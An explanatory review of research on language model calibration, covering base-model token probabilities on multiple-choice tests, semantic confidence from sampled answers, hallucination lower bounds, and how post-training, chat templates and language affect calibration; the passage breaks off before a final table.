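*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and from MMLU and three other datasets. The prompt labelled the options with letters and asked for a letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, often without any solved examples in the prompt. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five examples.

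Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, which suggests that the good results didn't come only from easy questions. The calibration curves include all the answer options, but the expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the top answer.

Two changes of format made calibration worse:

- **Options without letters.** In BIG Bench's default format, the model has to write out the chosen option in full. Kadavath and colleagues got poorer calibration this way. A letter is a single token, while a written answer takes several. If the model doesn't see the options at all, the problem is worse, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" then compete for probability although both are right.
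- **"None of the above".** Replacing the last option with this phrase lowered accuracy and harmed calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and 20 solved examples didn't fix the problem. With ordinary options, the model only has to judge which is most plausible. With "none of the above", it also has to judge whether the most plausible one is actually correct.

The second failure seems to come at least partly from how the models handle the phrase "none of the above", since a true/false test suggests that they can assess an option without comparing it to others. Kadavath and colleagues showed the models one proposed answer at a time, either the correct option or a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

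### Newer base models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide recent figures for MMLU, using a plain prompt and scoring all four options.

| Base model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 |

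The larger Gemma model has a much better Brier score than the smaller one but a higher ECE, so calibration doesn't always improve with size. Gemma 3 4B has a reasonable ECE, but its Brier score of 0.197 is worse than the 0.1875 it would get by giving every option a probability of 0.25.

All six accuracies are multiples of 1/285 after rounding, which suggests that the test used 285 questions, or five per subject. If so, the noise floor could be as high as 0.03, and the small ECE differences within the Llama and Qwen families mean little.

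Public pretraining checkpoints also let researchers test whether a model's confidence changes when it learns something. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B, another open model. The models wrote short answers to trivia and biomedical questions instead of choosing letters. The main tool is a contrast set, which contains only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. A confidence score based only on how hard a question looks would be the same at both checkpoints, so it would not show which one was correct.

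For Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions, confidence was measured as the total probability of answers with the same meaning. Its AUROC was 0.886 on the full question set, almost equal to the 0.890 of a predictor trained on the same checkpoints being tested. On the contrast set, confidence scored 0.760 and the predictor 0.825. Confidence therefore followed the model's changing knowledge less well than the full-set result suggested.

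Even the contrast-set AUROC can overstate how well a method works, because later checkpoints tend to be right more often. On TriviaQA, a baseline that assigned higher confidence to later Marin checkpoints, without using the questions, scored 0.783. Wang and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives equal weight to questions the model learned and questions it forgot. The baseline scores zero on that measure.

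### Contrary results from fine-tuned models

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied six factors, including the number of training steps, model size and whether the model had been pretrained. Confidence kept rising during training for both correct and incorrect predictions. The researchers concluded that the models don't learn to become calibrated, and that their results partly contradict the views that larger models are better calibrated and that pretraining improves calibration.

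Earlier evidence was mixed. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in hidden words, were calibrated on three classification tasks when the test data came from the same source as the training data. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were poorly calibrated on question answering, despite their high accuracy.

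Much of the disagreement probably comes from testing different things. Chen and colleagues followed models through training on particular labelled tasks, where memorising the examples is much easier than in pretraining on the Pile. The log-loss argument predicts that confidence will rise once a model fits its training examples almost perfectly. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that RoBERTa was well calibrated on its pretraining task of filling in hidden words, and argued that full fine-tuning makes the model forget the features responsible for that calibration. Chen and colleagues' results are therefore a warning about further training on small datasets, and they don't refute the next-token results for base models.

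### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

The next-token test compares a model's predictions with text, which can be wrong. Suppose that 70% of the passages that answer a certain question repeat a popular myth and 30% give the correct answer. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on this text, but it is badly overconfident as a source of facts because the myth is false. Kalai and colleagues note that base models reproduce errors from their training data.

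Multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring calibration about what is true, because answers are scored against a key. Kadavath and colleagues found large models well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to draw out common misconceptions, as long as the prompt listed the options. One possible reason is that exam questions in the training text usually come with correct answers, so the exam format makes the correct answer more likely. The same model might still repeat a misconception in a casual paragraph. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

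Token-level calibration is also easy to achieve, even for a weak model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly produce gibberish.

### Why a calibrated base model makes some factual errors

Kalai and Vempala mainly argue that calibration itself leads to false statements, even if the training text contains no errors. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

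Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern birthdays mentioned exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of birthday statements in new text will then concern birthdays that never appeared in training. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must also be new in this sense. But the training text contains no evidence about which new statements are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of the model's new statements will be false. A model could avoid these errors by only repeating birthdays from its training text, but it would then be miscalibrated, because it would give no probability to the new birthdays that make up about 20% of real statements.

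The original proof assumes error-free training text, no prompts, at most one fact per document, and unseen statements that are, on average, equally likely to be true. It also assumes that no unseen statement is far more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of these last two regularity assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the training corpus until the bound is uninformative.

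Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number if questions differ), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For birthdays with $s = 0.2$, the bound is about 0.19 − δ with a billion examples and about 0.08 − δ with a million, so the rule that 20% singletons means 20% errors needs a lot of data.

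A tester can't use an ECE measured on MMLU as $\delta$. To define $\delta$, take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above one particular threshold, and compare their total probability under the model with their total probability in real text. The difference is $\delta$. A small $\delta$ is a weaker requirement than a low ECE, and even a model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies it. Kalai and colleagues suggest estimating $\delta$ by comparing how often training samples and the model's outputs exceed the threshold.

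There are several replies to the claim that hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, is unavoidable:

- The argument doesn't cover facts that appear many times or follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong. They put most references to books and articles in the first group, so invented references need another explanation, such as limited model capacity.
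- Developers don't have to keep a model calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does simple calculations and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it doesn't match the distribution of ordinary text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.
- The errors needn't be confident ones. A calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365. Anyone who can see that probability knows the answer is a guess, but a reader who sees only the date does not.

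### Drift in long generations

The next-token test always gives the model real text to continue, but a model writing a long passage has to continue its own text, which may gradually become less like its training data. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* by having models generate long passages and measuring the entropy of their next-token predictions along the way. The entropy rate of a language is the uncertainty per token that remains given everything before it, and a model's average log loss on real text gives an upper bound on this rate. If long generations have the same statistics as the language, their entropy should stay at or below that bound.

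Entropy rose sharply as the generated passages got longer, both in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, and in Transformers, the type behind current language models. This happened even though the models' one-step predictions were good. These were 2019 models, so the size of the drift may be quite different today. The test is still useful because it needs only long samples and the model's own probabilities, with no answer key.

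## Testing a model on freely worded answers

Token probabilities can measure a model's confidence on a multiple-choice test because one letter stands for a whole answer, but an open question has no such token. A model can answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each string has its own probability. If these are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.07, the model's confidence in Paris is at least 0.62, even though no single string exceeds 0.35. The first token's probability doesn't measure confidence in the answer either, since "It" can begin "It's Paris" or "It's Lyon".

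The right measure of the model's confidence in the answer "Paris" is the total probability of all the strings that mean Paris. A tester can't list all of these strings but can estimate the total by sampling answers from the model.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, gives a procedure. For each question, the tester:

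1. writes a prompt with five solved examples in the desired style, followed by the question;
2. samples 50 answers at temperature 1;
3. groups the answers by meaning;
4. takes the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the semantic confidence;
5. marks that answer right or wrong against the reference answer.

The tester has to sample at temperature 1, because any other value changes the distribution being tested. A tester who samples at 0.7, for example, isn't measuring the model's own probabilities. This can affect the result, since *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing a suitable temperature can improve semantic calibration.

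Suppose 31 of the 50 answers mean Paris, 12 mean Lyon and 7 mean Marseille. The semantic confidence is 31/50 = 0.62, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38/50}$, or about 0.07. Paris is right, so this question contributes a confidence of 0.62 and an outcome of 1. The tester scores many such pairs together.

Nakkiran and colleagues used 10,000 questions per dataset, or the whole dataset if it was smaller. They scored the results with smooth ECE at a fixed width of 0.05, so the figures are roughly comparable to ordinary ECE with bins of that width.

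Adding questions doesn't remove the sampling error in each measured confidence. As an extreme case, suppose a model's true confidence is 0.62 on every question and it is right 62% of the time. The measured confidences will scatter around 0.62, at an average distance of about 0.055, and ECE with very narrow bins would be roughly that large even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Real datasets have a range of true confidences, which normally makes the effect smaller.

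### Errors from grouping and from taking the largest share

For mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues mostly grouped answers by extracting the final number or expression and comparing strings. For trivia, they needed a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to shorten any full-sentence answers to a name, number or short phrase and then judge whether pairs of answers agreed.

If this second model wrongly puts 9 of the 31 Paris answers in a separate group because they read "Paris, France", the confidence falls from 0.62 to 0.44. If it merges two different answers, the confidence is too high. Some answers have no obvious grouping. "1990" agrees with both "August 1990" and "March 1990", which contradict each other. The grouping also depends on the prompt. The one in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) treats "I think it's Jupiter" as equivalent to "Jupiter", so hedging has no effect on the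 measured confidence. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares two ways of clustering because that choice largely determines the results of such methods.

Taking the largest share biases the result upward even if the grouping is perfect. Suppose a model answers Paris half the time and Lyon half the time. One answer will usually be ahead by chance, so the larger share averages 0.556 with 50 samples and 0.623 with ten. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner has probably overestimated the value of the prize.

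To correct this, they choose the answer from 25 samples, measure its share in the other 25, and average over ten random splits. In the example, the held-out share averages exactly 0.5. But this method introduces a downward bias. If the true shares are 0.55 and 0.45, the smaller group will lead in the first 25 samples about 30% of the time, so the held-out share averages about 0.52. That is correct for the answers chosen but below the larger group's true share of 0.55.

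Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared the two estimates on five commercial models and three datasets. The held-out estimate gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. The ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, so with 50 samples the winner's curse explains very little of it. The grouping, which GPT-5.4 did for every model including itself, is harder to check.

### Semantic entropy

The same groups also give semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced before this work. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, state it as

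$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} \pi_x(k)\,\ln \pi_x(k),$$

where $\pi_x(k)$ is the probability of group $k$ on question $x$. For shares of 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14 it is 0.91 nats.

Semantic entropy depends on the whole distribution, whereas semantic confidence depends only on the top group. The entropy would have been 0.66 if the 19 other answers had all been Lyon and 1.78 if they had named 19 different cities, but the semantic confidence would still have been 0.62 either way.

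An entropy of 0.91 isn't a probability that the answer is right, so it can't be calibrated or miscalibrated as it stands. A tester can measure its discrimination, which is how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones, or fit a function that converts entropy into a probability and then test that probability's calibration. Papers don't always distinguish discrimination from calibration. Cox and colleagues, for example, call their measure of an uncertainty score "calibration", but they use AUROC, which measures discrimination.

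### Why next-token training might calibrate meanings

Pretraining does not explicitly score the meaning of an answer, so good semantic calibration needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues propose one by extending the log-loss argument from single tokens to whole answers.

They start with a grouping function $B$, which assigns every possible answer $z$ to question $x$ to one of $K$ groups. The model's probability for a group is the total over its strings:

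$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Let $k^*$ be the most probable group and $c_x$ its probability. A model is B-confidence-calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid c_x = c\bigr) = c,$$

where $y$ is the reference answer. $B$ doesn't have to concern meaning. It could sort answers by their first letter or by language, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping and not for another.

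One way to change the model is to choose a number $\tau(c)$ between −1 and 1 for each confidence level $c$, multiply the probability of every string in the top group by $e^{\tau(c)}$, and rescale so that all the probabilities sum to 1. If the top group has confidence 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them, setting $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$ lowers the confidence to 0.6. "Paris" and "It's Paris" both become less likely by the same factor. The log loss falls by 0.023 nats per question, the same reduction as in the single-token example.

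The theorem is that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its expected log loss. To see why, apply the reweighting gradually, with strength $\varepsilon$, and let $r$ be 1 if the reference answer is in the top group and 0 otherwise. The expected change in loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\varepsilon\tau(c)}\bigr) - \varepsilon\,\tau(c)\,r\bigr],$$

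and its slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $\mathbb{E}[\tau(c)(c - r)]$. If the model is overconfident at some level, a negative $\tau$ there makes the slope negative, so a small reweighting reduces the loss. If the model is calibrated at every level, the slope is zero for every choice of $\tau$. The loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, so a zero slope means that no reweighting helps. This holds for every model and every $B$, and there is also a version for models that are only nearly calibrated.

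The theorem leaves open whether pretraining removes all such reweightings. A language model can't adjust whole answers directly, because it only outputs next-token probabilities. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change its first token. The required change is

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl(1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr),$$

where $g_i$ is the chance that the answer will end up in the top group, given the tokens up to and including $z_i$. In the example $e^\tau$ is 0.64. A first token that guarantees Paris has $g = 1$, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. One that rules Paris out has $g = 0$ and keeps its weight. "It" leaves the matter open, with $g$ still around 0.7, and gets a factor of 0.75. A second theorem shows that a small circuit added to the model can make this change if the values of $g$ are available. So the reweighting is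 easy if the model can already predict where its answer is heading.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration under $B$ is equivalent to having no loss-reducing reweighting of this kind | Proved |
| If the values of $g$ are available, a small addition to the model can represent the reweighting | Proved, but only for representing it, not for learning it |
| Pretraining removes every reweighting that is easy for the model to learn | Assumed; an earlier theorem supports a weaker claim |
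| A base model is therefore calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone | Conjectured, and tested by experiment |

The third step is plausible because it requires only that training hasn't missed an easy improvement, not that the model is near the best possible one. Nakkiran and colleagues also use this step to explain why image classifiers are often miscalibrated. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of classifiers often keep training to reduce the number of errors, even as the loss gets worse.

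The argument covers only the top group. Calibrating the probabilities of all the groups at once would involve too many reweightings for a model to learn from its data. The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text, so it may not hold for TruthfulQA, whose questions are about common misconceptions.

### Results for base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two datasets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered with a word or short phrase, with a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) followed by the answer. For full-sentence answers, the examples in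 the prompt varied in structure to encourage different wordings of the same answer.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on short and full-sentence answers, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy, which served as a stand-in for overall capability. On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues had found that larger models tended to be better calibrated. The difference may come from the answer format, since a small model has to learn how lettered options work before its letter probabilities are informative. Most of the post-trained versions were less well calibrated than their base models, and in a comparison based on Mistral-7B, calibration worsened mainly after DPO.

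The base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Suppose a model reaches the correct result in 60% of its attempts at each problem and makes assorted mistakes in the rest. The correct result is then almost always the largest group, so the top answer is right on nearly 100% of problems, with a confidence of 0.6. This is roughly the pattern on GSM8K. A confidence of 0.6 is fair for a single attempt but too low for the winner of a vote among 50 attempts.

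The theory allows for this failure. To raise the probability of the correct result, the model would have to adjust its first token according to where its reasoning will lead, and on a hard problem it can't predict that before doing the work. The same base models were calibrated on the same mathematics datasets when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics as a subject isn't the cause. Some models, especially Qwen, reasoned even when told to answer in a single word, so the researchers discarded short-form mathematics answers that ran past 15 characters before the first line break.

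### Predicting calibration without an answer key

The conjecture implies that a model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers. A tester doesn't need to know any correct answers to check whether the model can easily learn this.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with rank-8 LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a set of added matrices that is very small compared with the model. For each training question, they sampled 50 answers from the base model and reduced each to its final result. They then trained the adapter to give those results directly from the question. For chain-of-thought answers, the adapter had to produce the results that the reasoning would have reached, including the wrong ones, without writing out the reasoning.

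On 2,000 held-out questions, they computed the adapter's log loss on the base model's answers and subtracted the base model's semantic entropy. The difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model's distribution over answers and the adapter's, which is zero if the adapter gives each answer the same probability as the base model does. They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and three answer styles, which gave 15 results.

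The base model's calibration error was small where the gap was small. Both were large for the chain-of-thought results and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it answered in full sentences. That last case is useful because without it the correlation might only reflect a difference between chain of thought and everything else. But it is only one case among 15, from one model family and one dataset. A tester could use the method to decide whether to trust semantic confidence on questions that nobody has answered yet, but it first needs checking on other models and subjects.

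### Tests and objections from 2026

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found a more favourable result for long reasoning. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets, mostly scientific. The average response length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens, depending on the dataset. Even at these lengths, agreement among the final answers was well calibrated, and it was the only one of the four sequence-level confidence measures they compared that was.

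This seems to contradict the chain-of-thought result, but the tests differ in several ways. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this part because those models couldn't handle the long-form task, so the study doesn't replicate the main finding either. The theory doesn't cover tuned models, so they could be calibrated or miscalibrated. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so good calibration on other datasets is quite possible.

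Müller and colleagues also grouped responses differently. For multiple-choice datasets, they asked about each option separately, turning one question into four yes-or-no questions, and grouped the responses by whether they labeled that option correct. They took ten samples per prompt, so a share near 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.15. One of their summary measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, but a model that is overconfident by 0.2 at every level would still have a perfect correlation. The reliability diagrams and ECE values are therefore better evidence of calibration.

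Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had an average semantic confidence of 0.835 but was right only 48% of the time. Sampling also requires many calls. Drawing 50 answers to each of SimpleQA's roughly 4,300 questions takes about 215,000 calls per model, before any grouping.

A more basic objection is that when a question has several correct answers, each answer's share of the samples can understate how often the model is right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of 20 sampled answers, 12 are ibuprofen, 6 are acetaminophen and 2 are wrong. Ibuprofen scores 0.6 and acetaminophen 0.3, although both drugs are correct and 90% of the samples are right.

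To measure the effect, they built a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with confidence based on agreement among samples:

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

The model goes from slightly overconfident to underconfident by 26 points as the questions get easier. Its confidence falls by 15 points between the first row and the last, compared with only 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang, Ni and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the correct answers and so alternate among more of them. They propose adding up the generation probabilities of several sampled answers. This gave better results on mixed sets of questions, but the sum doesn't distinguish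 a model that alternates between two right answers from one that alternates between two wrong ones.

The objection doesn't refute the theorem, which compares the model's answer with one reference answer drawn from the data. If 60% of real replies to the headache question say ibuprofen, a confidence of 0.6 in ibuprofen is calibrated in the theorem's sense, but a person marking the answers would accept ibuprofen every time. The procedure therefore suits questions with a single correct answer. The four datasets of Nakkiran and colleagues mostly contain such questions.

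Cox and colleagues point out that a model may also give quite different distributions of answers to two questions with the same meaning, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" If the top answer gets 0.9 on one wording and 0.4 on the other, neither figure describes the model's confidence about the fact. Cox and colleagues spread the samples over several paraphrases, which improved discrimination without reducing accuracy. In this example the pooled figure would be 0.65, which better summarizes the model's confidence about the fact but is wrong for either wording alone.

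## Comparing a base model with its released chat version

Most people never use a base model, only a chat version that has gone through post-training. The most common way to test how post-training affects calibration is to give both models the same questions and compare their scores. This requires only the two finished models, so anyone can do it when a developer has published the weights of both.

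The difference between the scores is the net effect of everything the developer did after pretraining. If ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.11, supervised tuning may have added 0.02 and preference tuning 0.04, or supervised tuning may have added 0.10 and reinforcement learning removed 0.04. Researchers need versions of the model from separate stages to tell these cases apart. For example, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) plots the calibration of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU beside that of versions tuned with SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method).

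### The GPT-4 calibration plots

The best-known example of the test is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, read the model's log probability for each of the letters A to D, and sorted all these confidences into bins. The ECE is 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model, whose diagram is labelled "ppo". PPO is proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that developers often use for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF.

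The first figure is low enough to be mostly noise. With ten bins and evenly spread confidences, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.007 on 20,000 predictions, four for each of 5,000 questions. OpenAI didn't say how many questions the subset contained. It also withheld the model's size, how its training data was constructed and the training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the test or work out which part of post-training had caused the change. The "ppo" label suggests that reinforcement learning came last, but the second diagram also reflects any earlier tuning.

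GPT-4 was at least as capable after post-training, although its calibration worsened. OpenAI found that the base and RLHF models did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, and that the RLHF model was much more accurate on TruthfulQA. Post-training can improve a model's choice of answers while making its probabilities less reliable.

A chat model's probabilities can still be useful after this loss. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability. This compares two generations of models, so it doesn't show what post-training did to either one.

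Most companies don't offer the base versions of their commercial models, so outsiders usually can't compare calibration before and after post-training. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. These shares seem high, but without the base models we can't tell how much post-training contributed.

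### Changed weights and the chat template

The three-way design of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separates the effect of the changed weights from that of the template. These are the ECEs on MMLU:

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Chat, plain prompt | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
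| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the changed weights and the template contribute about equally, adding 0.051 and 0.049. For Qwen3 4B, the weights add 0.197 and the template only 0.002. Across the six models, the weights add 13.1 percentage points on average and the template 2.7. The two 4B models account for about two-thirds of the total increase from the weights, so the average isn't a good guide to any one model.

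Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with the new weights and by another 1.1 with the template, but the Brier score got worse at both steps, by 6.5 and 1.5 points. The penalty for confident wrong answers outweighed the gain from the extra right ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they score all four options, but their numbers look like top-answer scores. With its template, Gemma 3 4B is right 58.1% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.416. An all-option score couldn't exceed 0.36 at that accuracy, because the four probabilities sum to at most 1. A model that put all its probability on one letter would have a top-answer score of 0.419 at that accuracy, close to the reported figure. The three versions of each model can still be compared with one another, but not with OpenAI's 0.074, which covers every option. If these are top-answer scores, the base Gemma 3 4B's 0.197 is also better than it first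 appears, since a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would score 0.25.

On this reading, some chat models are also close to the maximum possible overconfidence. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its error rate. Gemma 3 4B gets 41.9% of answers wrong and has an ECE of about the same size, so it must give nearly every answer a confidence close to 1. With their templates, all the Qwen and Gemma models have ECEs above 80% of their error rates, while the two Llama models have ECEs a little over half of theirs. In each family, the smaller model's ECE is higher partly because it makes more mistakes.

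The limit also helps explain the Qwen3 4B row. If its ECE consists entirely of overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so adding the template raised average confidence from about 0.94 to 0.97. Accuracy rose by about as much, from 0.70 to 0.73.

This design doesn't fully isolate the effect of the template. The plain prompt introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", whereas the chat prompt tells the model to answer the question, so the wording changes along with the markers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also didn't test the base model with the template, so the template effect was measured only on the tuned weights. With apparently only about 285 questions, a template effect of 0.02 or 0.03 on one model could be due to chance. But ECE rose in all six models, which is harder to explain by chance, even though the models answered the same questions.

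### How opening words distort the test

As noted earlier, a letter test can be misleading when a chat model begins its replies with words such as "Sure". He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format of the reply. For a reply that may or may not begin with an answer letter,

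$$p(\text{B}) = p(\text{B} \mid \text{letter first}) \times p(\text{letter first}).$$

Opening words lower the second factor, so a chat model that is overconfident in its answers can appear underconfident.

He and colleagues compared Llama with Vicuna, a chat model built on it, and Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks and at sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The chat models usually began their answers with a letter, but the base models tended not to. Without solved examples, the base models put little probability on the letters and were underconfident. Adding five solved examples fixed both problems.

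A test without examples can therefore make the base model look worse than the chat model. Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated among the answer letters, giving its chosen letter 70% of their total probability and being right 70% of the time. If it begins its answer with a letter only 30% of the time, its measured confidence is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is 0.49 below its accuracy. A chat model with the same accuracy that always begins with a letter, and gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.9, has an error of 0.20.

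He et al. also tried putting an opening bracket before the answer letter. The bracket removes most of the uncertainty about format, so the letter probabilities that follow better measure confidence in the answer. With this format, the base models' confidence depended less on whether the prompt included examples.

In tests by He and colleagues, every chat model had a higher average ECE across the tasks and formats than its base model. Solved examples made little difference to the chat models' calibration, so unfamiliarity with the answer format doesn't fully explain why it was worse. At larger sizes, the accuracy gap between base and chat models shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained large.

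Opening words before the answer letter probably have little effect on the MMLU results in the table above, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ended both prompts with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural next token. In the chat version, they put "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn.

### Languages outside the tuning data

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, compared open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on GlobalMMLU, which has the same roughly 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages. For each question, they scored the candidate answers and normalised the scores into probabilities. The tuned versions were more overconfident in every language, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data, so a tester who checks only the subjects and languages in that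 data could miss some of the harm to calibration.

Many developers don't publish their tuning data, so a tester can often say only that a released model was unlikely to have been tuned on Yoruba. Huang and colleagues therefore also tuned models themselves on datasets that contain no Yoruba. On the Yoruba questions, confidence rose but accuracy didn't change. Tuning seems to have concentrated the probabilities on fewer options even where it taught the model nothing about the answers.

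The size of the effect varied a lot with the model and the tuning data. Averaged over the GlobalMMLU languages, Gemma 2 2B's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317 after tuning on the OpenHermes dataset, while its accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. After tuning on Tulu 3 instead, its ECE rose to 0.185. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.023 to just over 0.07 with either dataset.

An English calibration test can mislead people who use a chat model in a less common language. Tuning raised accuracy along with confidence in English, so calibration can look acceptable there even if the model became more confident in another language without becoming more accurate.

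### Paraphrased questions

Cox and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question affects base and chat models differently. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they drew 12 answers, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases. They turned the answers into vectors and measured uncertainty by how spread out the vectors were.

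The table gives the AUROC of this measure, so it concerns discrimination.

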